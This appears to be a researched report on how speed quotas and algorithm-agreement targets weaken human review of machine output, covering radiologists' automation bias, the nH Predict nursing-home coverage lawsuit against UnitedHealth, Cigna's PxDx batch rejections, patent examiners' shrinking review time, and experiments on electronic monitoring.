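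These results may conflict partly because the AI's advice arrived at different points in the decision. People who have already decided need time to reconsider, so time pressure may lead them to ignore the AI. If they see the AI's answer first, they need time to form an independent view, and may accept the answer when rushed. Professionals who check a machine's finished work usually see its answer first, as when a pharmacist approves a label drafted by software.

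People also differ in how they use AI assistance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), participants solved logic puzzles with several types of AI assistance. Time pressure changed which types were most useful, and participants who tended to rely too much on the AI used the assistance differently from the others. An average across all participants can therefore hide opposite effects in different people.

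Removing a time limit may not be enough to make people question an AI's advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions but also tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. This was only a trend, and the participants chose to take longer rather than being given more time.

### Radiologists reading faster, with and without AI

Radiologists can miss more when they read faster, even without AI. In a small experiment, Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 of similar complexity twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60 (P = .032), and four of the five radiologists missed more at the faster speed.

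The increase from 10% to about 27% is large, but five people are too few to establish its size for radiologists in general. Both figures are also rates per scan, not miss rates. According to Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma*, five of the major misses at the faster speed were in the simplest cases. Radiologists who hurry can apparently overlook obvious problems as well as subtle ones, so keeping only the difficult scans out of a fast queue would not prevent all of these misses.

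By contrast, a two-year study at a London teaching hospital found that reporting speed seemed to contribute less to errors than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020). The two findings can both be true. In ordinary work, radiologists can put a complex scan aside until they are less tired, and the fastest may be the most skilled, as with the smear readers in the Genius trial. Neither explanation applies when an experimenter doubles everyone's speed or an employer imposes a fixed pace.

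Wrong AI advice can have a larger effect than speed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

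| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But these figures don't show how many mistakes the AI caused, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

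The Radiological Society of North America reports a similar gap. When the AI was right, doctors' accuracy was 92.8% if it explained its advice by pointing to features of the particular image, and 85.3% if its explanation was more general. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1% respectively. Doctors also spent less time considering the advice when the explanation was image-specific. An employer might welcome the time saved, but these explanations did not protect against the AI's errors.

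Written explanations can also mislead people. Song and colleagues found that rationales written by language models led readers of chest images to accept correct advice but could also make them rely on wrong suggestions, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Expertise seemed to offer some protection. Similarly, the pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI.

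But professionals can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two partly overlap. This makes it unlikely that doctors generally follow AI blindly. They may still be poor at recognising its errors, because a person can discount good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next.

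### Better on average, worse on the AI's own errors

Because AI advice is usually right, it can make professionals more accurate overall while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect. Among students, incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. If the effects for all participants stayed the same size, the AI would improve their average accuracy as long as it was right at least about 27% of the time.

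The same can happen to the miss rate. Suppose pharmacists face 100 prescriptions with errors, and that software flags 90 of them and wrongly approves the other 10. In this invented example, a pharmacist working alone misses one error in five. With the software's help, the pharmacist catches nearly all the flagged errors but becomes less careful about prescriptions that the software has approved:

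| Errors missed | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 90 that the AI flags | 18 | 4 |
| Of the 10 that the AI approves | 2 | 6 |
| Of all 100 | 20 | 10 |

The overall miss rate has halved, from 20% to 10%, so patients are safer. But the miss rate for the AI's own errors, which the human check is meant to catch, has tripled, from 20% to 60%.

A manager who sees only the overall improvement may decide that pharmacists now have time to spare. *Between automation and alienation*, a commentary on radiologists' well-being, warns that employers can turn efficiency gains from AI into productivity targets. Suppose the pharmacist in the example responds to a new target by checking only flagged prescriptions, so that nobody checks the ones the AI approves. All 10 errors that the AI approved then get through, and the overall miss rate rises to 14%, which is still lower than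 when the pharmacist worked alone.

The weakness becomes harmful if the software gets worse, perhaps because a pharmacy starts stocking pills the model was not trained on. If the software approved 30 of the 100 errors instead of 10, the hurried pharmacist would miss about 33, compared with 20 for a pharmacist working without AI.

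## Insurance reviewers judged against an algorithm's prediction

Pharmacy chains and smear laboratories told checkers how much work to finish. Staff at naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home stays for health insurers, reportedly had to make patients' stays match the length an algorithm had predicted. Under such a target, a reviewer who overrules the software scores worse than one who accepts its prediction. The evidence comes from leaked documents, staff accounts and an unfinished lawsuit, and none of it measures how many bad predictions reviewers let through.

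### From a prediction to the end of coverage

naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. A UnitedHealth Group subsidiary bought the company in 2020 and it became Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

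Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient who has left hospital will stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. Patients suing the company allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the tool estimates how much function the patient may regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and their risk of returning to hospital.

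Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described one such prediction in an article excerpted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day.

Medicare coverage depends on whether the patient still needs skilled care every day and can practically get it only in a skilled nursing facility. A prediction based on similar patients can't establish whether a particular patient meets that test. Even if the software predicted the median stay perfectly, half of the patients would stay longer.

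According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, two groups of people review a case after the prediction is made and before coverage ends. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, collect the facility's records and may approve more days but may not refuse them. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is still necessary, a medical director, who is a doctor, decides whether to end coverage. If coverage is to end, the nursing home gives notice to the patient, who can appeal to an independent review organisation. The patient receives a detailed explanation only if they appeal.

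The company says its medical directors never rely on nH Predict to deny care. But coordinators use it to help decide when to review each stay, so the prediction can affect when someone asks whether the patient should leave. Coordinators also choose which cases the medical directors see. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, compared with 122 medical directors. A target for coordinators could therefore change who loses coverage even if no medical director looked at a prediction.

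Patients and nursing homes in several states noticed that coverage often ended on the predicted discharge date, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove that staff were following the software. The dates could also match because the prediction was accurate, or because a review was scheduled for the predicted date and led to a denial.

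### The 1% target

The reported target for 2023 was a margin of 1%. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, attributes this figure to naviHealth's internal documents and writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry. The patients' complaint gives the same margin, citing a STAT article published on November 14, 2023.

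One percent of Walter's predicted 16.6 days is about four hours. No whole number of days falls within that margin, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. If a coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 15 days each, the margin is three days out of a total of 300. If one patient then needs ten extra days, the coordinator has to hope that others recover early, or press for them to leave.

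Chance alone would usually put an individual coordinator outside the 1% margin. If the predictions are right on average but individual stays typically differ from them by about eight days, a coordinator with 100 patients who let every stay run its proper course would land within the margin only about one time in seven. To hit the target regularly, the coordinator would have to steer stays towards the prediction. An average over tens of thousands of patients could meet the target without any steering, so the pressure on coordinators depends heavily on whether naviHealth applied it to individuals, teams or the whole company.

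### Documents, staff accounts and the company's denial

STAT's reporters relied on internal sources, confidential company documents and court records, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*. The documents are the best evidence that a target existed, while the evidence of pressure comes at least partly from employees. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* reports STAT's finding that medical staff were pressured to end payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm.

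Employees apparently faced pressure before the 2023 target. In July 2023, STAT quoted internal messages from 2021 in which employees complained that their superiors were refusing attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Some of the patients still needed daily infusions for infections. These employees had evidently noticed that the prediction was wrong for their patients, so the check failed after they had found the error.

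The lawsuit adds little independent evidence on this point. The complaint cites STAT for both the target and the discipline. It also alleges that the company told employees not to deviate from rigid criteria, but it does so "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their clients believe but can't yet prove.

UnitedHealth told the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and after going home. It called the suit's allegations "unfounded" in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The company denied the complaint's entire paragraph about targets and discipline in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. That paragraph contains several claims, so it is unclear from the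 denial whether the company disputes that the target existed, that it worked as alleged, or only that anyone lost their job over it.

In December 2023, STAT reported, citing a current employee and internal documents, that the company's managers had told reviewers in early November to stop following separate restrictions on nursing-home care and to use more of their own discretion. The change came as members of Congress and federal regulators were examining insurers' denials more closely.

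### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for nursing-home care from July 1 and ended coverage about 19 days later. According to the complaint, Lokken's muscles were still weak at that point and physical therapy had barely begun. The family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until Lokken died a year later. Lokken's estate and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

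In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the patients argue that software made them instead. Tunheim also excused the patients from completing Medicare's appeals process. They had alleged that the company answered each successful appeal with a new denial and paid the few claims that were about to reach a court. A judge has to assume that such allegations are true at that stage of a case, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

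UnitedHealth had offered documents on how it evaluated the medical directors involved in nursing-home claims. The District Court's *Order* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge on March 9, also required performance evaluations, pay and disciplinary records going back to November 2017 for all the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on nursing-home care. Those records could show whether coordinators who departed from the prediction got worse reviews, and whether this began with nH Predict. The judge did not require the company to hand over the tool's source code or data, and did not yet decide whether the tool determines coverage.

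The same order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the contractor and the tool were introduced together, the comparison can't separate their effects, and it is even weaker evidence about the effect of a target set for 2023.

On September 1, 2026, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect revise prices a regulator has accepted (District Court, *Minute Entry*, 2026). According to the patients' lawyers in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth said it had not understood the patients' theory of damages well enough to raise the defence earlier. The court has not yet decided whether the case can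 proceed on behalf of all affected patients. The patients' expert evidence on that question was due on September 14 under the District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), but the September 1 ruling extended the deadline to October 14.

A verdict may still leave the quality of the reviews unclear, because the remaining claims depend on whether the company kept a promise about who would decide. A doctor can make a poor decision even when making it personally.

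### Why 90% reversed does not mean 90% wrong

The patients allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on their claim that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also allege this on information and belief, and UnitedHealth denies it. Even if the reversal figure is correct, it does not measure the error rate, because the people who appeal are a small and unusual group. They may have stronger cases, relatives who can help, or new medical records that the first reviewer never saw.

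Potter reports that insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Out of every 100 denials, patients appealed 12 and won about 10, and nobody reviewed the other 88. The appeal data therefore show only that the share of wrong denials was between about 10%, if all 88 were correct, and about 98%, if none were.

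The complaint's own appeal rate, 0.2%, makes the range even wider. That rate also comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare, so it should not be combined with a reversal rate for Medicare Advantage.

The complaint also leaves out decisions by the independent organisations that hear the first appeal when coverage of a nursing-home stay ends, counting only reversals by the insurer or by federal administrative judges. The first five patients described in the complaint made about nine first appeals of various kinds and won two. These patients are no more representative than the 90% figure, because people who quickly win their coverage back have little reason to sue.

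Even the true share of denials that are wrong would not give the algorithm's error rate, because only some predictions lead to denials. Suppose the software makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them lead to denials, and 90 of those denials are wrong. Then 90% of the denials are wrong, but they reveal errors in only 9% of the predictions. The other 900 predictions may include more errors, such as predictions that were too short but that a coordinator overruled. A human check is supposed to catch these errors, and they never show up in appeals.

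### Cigna's PxDx and 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over PxDx, a system that compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. When the codes don't match, the claim goes to a doctor, who can reject many claims in one batch. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that they spent about one second.

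A doctor who averages 1.2 seconds per claim can sign off 50 claims a minute, or 3,000 an hour. A person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor can't have opened the patient's record for a typical claim. The doctor could have reviewed a few claims carefully and kept that average, but not many. Spending one minute on a single claim in a batch of 100 would leave about 0.6 seconds for each of the other 99.

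Cigna has said that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, that it speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because patients have already had the treatment. Patients can still end up with the bill, though. Cigna's explanation also undermines the case for having a doctor sign the rejections, because the doctor adds nothing if mismatched codes are enough to reject a claim. A doctor's review could matter if a patient's history might justify the test despite the mismatch, but the doctor would then need to read that history.

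The 1.2-second figure shows that a clinician's signature can involve almost no review when the software allows approval in bulk. It measures how quickly doctors worked, so it doesn't by itself show that Cigna set them a time limit.

### No time to disagree, or a penalty for disagreeing

A speed target can leave a reviewer too little time to discover that the software is wrong. An agreement target rates reviewers by how closely their decisions match the software's output, so correcting an error lowers their rating. Even a reviewer without automation bias may therefore follow a prediction they know is bad.

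In an invented example, nH Predict's estimate is too short for 20 of 100 patients. A coordinator under a speed target has time to read half the files, finds 10 of the 20 and extends their stays, for a miss rate of 50%. A second coordinator has plenty of time and recognises 18, but extends only 4 stays because extending more would move their average too far from the algorithm's predictions, for a miss rate of 80%. Doubling the time both coordinators have might prevent most of the first one's misses but none of the second one's.

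Records of pace would reveal only the first problem. The second coordinator spends a normal amount of time on each file and would catch 90% of seeded errors in a test that didn't count towards the target. To find the second problem, an employer would have to compare what reviewers recognised with what they did, or ask an outside clinician to judge the same cases without seeing the prediction.

An agreement target also makes the software look more accurate than it is. If coordinators end stays close to the predicted date, a manager may take the match as proof that the predictions were right. If the company then adds those stays to the database, later predictions will be based partly on patients who left because of an earlier prediction.

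Insurers have a legitimate reason to check cases where coordinators disagree with the algorithm. One coordinator may approve weeks of unnecessary care that another would refuse, and UnitedHealth argues in its memorandum that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. A large departure from the prediction could be a good reason for a second clinician to review the case. But a 1% margin would flag nearly everyone, and an insurer that penalizes coordinators for exceeding it assumes the software was right before anyone has reviewed the case.

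### Rules that require an individual review

Federal rules already require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider a patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary (42 CFR 422.101). A physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must also review a case before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary (42 CFR 422.566). An insurer that ended coverage merely because a predicted date had arrived would break these rules. However, federal regulators don't object to the tools themselves. In 2023, as UnitedHealth's memorandum points out, they called tools for managing the use of care "an important means" of coordinating it and reducing inappropriate use.

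Neither regulation sets a minimum review time or forbids insurers from rating reviewers by how closely they agree with an algorithm's prediction. An insurer could therefore have a qualified doctor look at every file and still discourage the coordinators from recommending longer stays.

Some states have added their own rules. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans from letting AI deny care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves that decision for a licensed clinician. However, Tunheim dismissed claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California laws that required reasonable, individual evaluation of insurance claims, because Medicare's own standards already covered how these insurers make decisions. The same reasoning would probably keep Medicare Advantage patients like Lokken from relying on the newer California law.

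## Patent examiners with less time per application

Patent examiners in the United States get a set number of hours for each application, and the number shrinks with every promotion. Like the other checkers in this report, they look for flaws in a submission, work to a quota, and have to accept the submission if they find none. But the submissions come from inventors rather than machines, so this case tests the effect of a time quota, not how people respond to AI output.

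### Two counts per application

An application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define what the owner could stop others from making or using. The examiner compares the claims with earlier patents, applications and publications, known as the prior art. A claim isn't new if a single earlier document covers it. It is obvious if a skilled person could have reached it by modifying or combining what was known. Obviousness takes the longest to show because the examiner has to find documents that together cover the invention and explain why someone would combine them.

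The examiner then sends a first decision, called an office action, which usually rejects at least some claims. The applicant disputes the rejection or rewrites the claims, and the examiner either allows the patent or issues a final rejection. The law puts the burden of proof on the office, so an examiner who can't state a reason for rejection must grant the patent. A grant also needs almost no written justification, so finding nothing wrong is the quickest way to finish, as it is with cervical smears.

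The US Patent and Trademark Office measures examiners' output in "counts". Every application is worth two, according to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), and the first office action earns the most. The office turns counts into hours using a standard time for the technology, from about 19 to 35 hours, and a factor for the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale:

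hours per application = standard hours for the technology ÷ grade factor

The standard hours for an application are divided by a factor that rises with the examiner's grade, from 0.7 at GS-7 to 1.0 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14. If the standard is 30 hours, a GS-7 examiner gets about 43 hours and a GS-14 examiner gets about 22. An examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of examining has a production score of 105%. Budens (2014) told Congress that the office had not significantly adjusted most production goals between 1976 and the reforms of 2010.

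Examiners can lose their jobs for missing this quota. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners for its report *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025). In most groups, examiners said they often didn't complete a thorough search of the prior art because they ran out of time. They could earn bonuses for output but not for quality. Examiners in every group also described working unpaid hours. Some examined applications while on vacation. Taking vacation lowers an examiner's target because the office bases it on hours on the clock. The official hours therefore understate how long some checks take.

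### The same examiner before and after a promotion

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to study what happens when an examiner has less time. They collected records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. They worked out the grade and experience of about 9,000 examiners from staff rosters obtained under freedom of information law. Examiners granted 68% of the applications.

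Their main analysis compares each examiner with the same person at other grades, while allowing for changes across the whole office from year to year. A second version also allows for the examiner's years of experience. The table shows the hours for two technologies and the change in the grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points:

| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Change in grant rate | Change, allowing for experience |
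|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign first actions | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

At GS-14, examiners have about half as much time per application as at GS-7 and grant 10 to 19 more patents per 100 applications. The lower figure is safer because most examiners leave GS-7 within a year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the first promotions from the effect of what examiners learn in their first years on the job.

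The pattern is clearer from GS-12 upwards, where examiners often stay at a grade for several years. The grant rate jumps at each promotion, then falls again if the examiner stays at the grade long enough. Examiners with nine or more years at GS-14 had a grant rate more than 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached it. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually get better at building a case for rejection, until they are promoted again and lose some of the time they need to do it.

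According to Written Description (2014), a patent law blog, an earlier study by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, with some evidence that this wasn't only because of who stayed in the job. But Lemley and Sampat had no data on promotions. When Frakes and Wasserman separated experience from promotion, long experience was no longer associated with a higher grant rate.

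### Less searching and fewer obviousness rejections

Examiners cut back most on the slowest work, rejecting applications for obviousness, as would be expected if they were short of time. Obviousness made up 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share was about 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Rejections on other grounds, such as lack of novelty, levelled out but did not fall.

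The evidence on searching is weaker. Examiners found 55% of the prior art listed in granted patents, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share was 5 points lower at pay grade GS-14, but only 2 points lower after allowing for experience. This share is also a crude measure of search effort, because it leaves out rejected applications and depends on how many documents the applicant chose to list.

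### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

A higher grant rate doesn't by itself show that examiners missed more flaws. The rate could also rise with seniority because GS-7 examiners reject good applications out of caution, or because GS-14 examiners are better at getting applicants to narrow their claims until they deserve a patent.

To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application and apply broadly similar standards. After adjusting for examiners' experience, patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

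That gap is larger than it looks, because most patents granted at GS-14 would also have been granted at GS-7. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 60 of 100 applications, and half of those patents, 30, also succeed at both foreign offices. At GS-14 the examiner grants 70, and the share succeeding abroad falls to 43%, which is again 30. On these figures, none of the ten extra patents succeeded at both offices. The estimate is uncertain, and the data would also fit a fall of only 3 points, which would mean about three of the ten succeeded. Applicants also abandon foreign applications for commercial reasons, so failure abroad does not prove that a patent is bad. Still, the result is hard to explain if senior examiners grant more patents simply because they are better at recognising good inventions.

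Later work by the same researchers is consistent with this. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, the extra patents also seemed to contain more mistakes, judging by later challenges in the United States. Applicants were no more likely to appeal rejections by examiners with less time, so the errors seem to have been mostly wrongful grants.

These figures don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many of the applications deserved rejection. If 40 in every 100 did, and an examiner rejected all 40 at GS-7 but wrongly granted 10 of them at GS-14, the examiner's miss rate would have risen from zero to 25%.

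### What else a promotion changes

This design supports a causal conclusion better than a comparison of busy and quiet workers. In the Houston hospital, busy shifts could also have brought harder cases and more interruptions. Here, the time per application falls on a fixed schedule, whatever is in the examiner's queue. Supervisors assigned applications within each technology group more or less at random, and Frakes and Wasserman checked this using application features that examiners can't alter. The share of applications previously filed abroad did not change meaningfully with promotion, and the share from large companies barely changed from GS-11 upwards. The rise in grant rates appeared in all 37 technology groups they examined, although in a few it began only after the first promotion.

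Promotion brings other changes besides a shorter deadline, including higher pay. But examiners also get raises within a grade, and their grant rates did not keep climbing with those raises. The office might also have promoted examiners just as they began to grant more readily, but those it promoted fastest tended to grant less.

Supervision is a more serious problem. Until late in GS-13, a senior colleague must approve an examiner's decisions. Examiners then gain the right to sign first actions alone, and at GS-14 they can sign everything. The last two rises in the grant rate could come from weaker oversight. The step from GS-12 to GS-13 is a better test, since it cuts time by 13% without formally changing who reviews the work. The grant rate rose by 3.3 points at that step, or 1.7 after allowing for experience. This test is still imperfect, because examiners must pass legal tests to reach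 GS-13 and supervisors may informally relax as they come to trust someone. The decline in rejections is concentrated in those for obviousness, which favours time as the explanation, because an examiner who was merely getting away with less work would have little reason to cut back on that ground in particular.

Time probably does matter, then, but some of the 10 to 19 points may belong to looser supervision and other effects of seniority.

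### Giving examiners more time

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling the time all examiners get per application would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 percentage points, or roughly 40,000 to 100,000 fewer patents a year. By 2019 they were briefing congressional staff on a proposal for more examination time, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Jotwell reports that they put the cost at $660 million a year and the savings at over $900 million, because fewer bad patents would mean less litigation and fewer drawn-out applications.

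The office did add time that year, about 9% on average. It told GAO that decisions failing the legal requirements then fell by 27%, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in 2023. This fits the promotion study, but the figures are counts of bad decisions, not error rates. The office also changed its performance appraisals and search tools in the same period. GAO found that the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect of the extra time. Officials said that adding more would bring diminishing returns.

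The promotion study would now be harder to repeat. The USPTO told the Senate that it planned to use software from October 2020 to match each application to the best-suited examiner. If the software sends harder applications to senior examiners, researchers can no longer directly compare their grant rates with those of junior colleagues.

The office's own quality scores are a poor substitute. For examiners at GS-12 and above, the office divided the number of reviewed decisions with a clear error by all the decisions the examiner issued, including those nobody had reviewed. Supervisors had to review about 6% of decisions, so an examiner with clear errors in every reviewed decision could have an error rate of only about 6%. GAO confirmed that such an examiner could pass. Supervisors could also choose which decisions to review and leave some errors out of the evaluation.

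### AI search tools and the higher quota

The office has used AI mainly to search for prior art. Examiners can use it to find documents similar to an application or to a document they have already found, and by September 2023 they had run more than 1.3 million such queries. But in the office's surveys, examiners said the AI tools made examination take longer and were not yet useful. GAO reported in 2025 that the office tracked how often examiners used the tools but had not assessed whether the tools helped them find better prior art.

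In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot in which AI searched for prior art before examination began. The office's director told Congress in March 2026 that the AI search assistant delivered "a top ten list of prior art", according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026). The office had planned to accept at least 3,200 applications and extended the pilot to June 2026 to learn more about its effectiveness (USPTO, 2026). It granted only 76 of 169 requests to take part, and little information about the results has come out since the pilot closed, according to *AI Use at the USPTO*, a newsletter from the law firm OBWB.

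A list of ten documents could help an examiner with little time, but the examiner might not search beyond it, just as smear readers under a production target stopped looking beyond the fields their computer had selected. If the one document that makes an invention obvious isn't among the ten, nothing on the screen would show that it's missing.

The office raised the quota in the same month it launched the pilot. A "fully successful" rating now requires 100% of the production goal, up from 95%, which leaves an examiner at the minimum with 5% less time per application. For examiners at the most senior grade, GS-15, the office also raised the grade factor from 1.35 to 1.45, and the two changes together cut their time per application by about 12%. Examiners now get an extra hour for an applicant's list of prior art only if it has at least 50 references; previously, ten pages were enough.

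By Frakes and Wasserman's estimates, a 5% cut would add about one grant per 100 applications. The real effect could be smaller, because many examiners already exceeded the old minimum and the office tightened supervision at the same time. Supervisors must now do at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter, up from two, and a shorter review of every first action by senior examiners. Quality and production still count equally in the overall rating, but the weight of each rose from 30% to 40%. Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* that some examiners nevertheless expected quality to slip.

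A year later, the backlog of unexamined applications had fallen from 838,000 to about 756,000, according to GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality* (November 2026). The office had also cut training and expanded the use of AI search. Examiners and others told GAO that the higher workload and reduced training could lower quality and keep attrition high. The office plans to use AI further, and its acting patents commissioner said in October that AI agents could help shorten the review process to one year (Graham 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

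Nobody appears to have measured how the higher quota and the AI tools together affect the number of bad patents. The office changed the quota, supervision, training and software at nearly the same time, so a simple comparison of patents from before and after October 2025 couldn't separate their effects. Researchers could instead compare GS-15 examiners, who lost about 12% of their time, with GS-14 examiners, who lost about 5% and are subject to the same new reviews. The sample would be small, since GS-15 examiners handled less than 3% of applications in Frakes and Wasserman's data. The European and Japanese decisions needed to judge the patents could also take years.

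## Studies of electronic monitoring: output, quality and stress

A promoted patent examiner may have both less time to review applications and looser supervision, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the extra patents granted. Experiments on monitoring can separate the effect of being watched from that of having more work, because researchers can give everyone the same work and change only what they record. But most participants have been students or clerical workers, and few had to check anyone else's work.

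### Neglecting what nobody records

In *Effects of supervisory monitoring on productivity and quality of performance* (Brewer and Ridgway, 1998), participants did two tasks while a supervisor periodically monitored one or both. When the supervisor seemed interested in quantity, participants produced more on the monitored task but did less of the unmonitored task, and did it less well. In a second experiment, which compared several ways of monitoring, these effects were strongest when the supervisor explicitly emphasised quantity. Monitoring made performance worse on a combined measure of quantity and quality. Brewer and Ridgway think participants had changed how they balanced speed and accuracy.

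In 2002, Stanton and Julian found that electronically monitored employees concentrated on the monitored aspects of their work and disregarded the others, according to *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022). The same could happen within a single task, such as verifying a prescription, if a dashboard counts only the approvals.

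Factory workers in China also gave up quality for quantity when their pay depended on quantity. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015), inspectors secretly checked the quality of the workers' output, which management did not observe, and found that it fell after the factories introduced this performance pay. Because the experiment changed pay, it can't show what recording quantity would do by itself. But it does show that the trade-off occurs among employees doing their real jobs, not only among students in a laboratory.

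### Recording mistakes instead of speed

Monitoring can also make people more accurate, if it records accuracy and there is enough at stake. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, gave 91 students four boxes of euro coins to take home. Each student had to identify the value and country of origin of 780 coins by the next day, for €20. The amount of work was the same for everyone, but the students worked under three different arrangements:

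| | Boxes checked | Mistakes allowed in that box | Penalty for more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | None | – | – |
| Weak incentives | 1 of 4 | 10 | €1 |
| Strong incentives | 1 of 4 | 2 | €15 |

The €1 penalty did not improve the work, while the €15 penalty, three-quarters of the pay, reduced mistakes by 40%. No group had its work checked without a penalty, so the improvement may have come more from the threat of losing that much money than from being watched. Still, checking a quarter of the work was enough to improve all of it, which is encouraging for an employer who wants to re-check a sample of a pharmacist's approvals.

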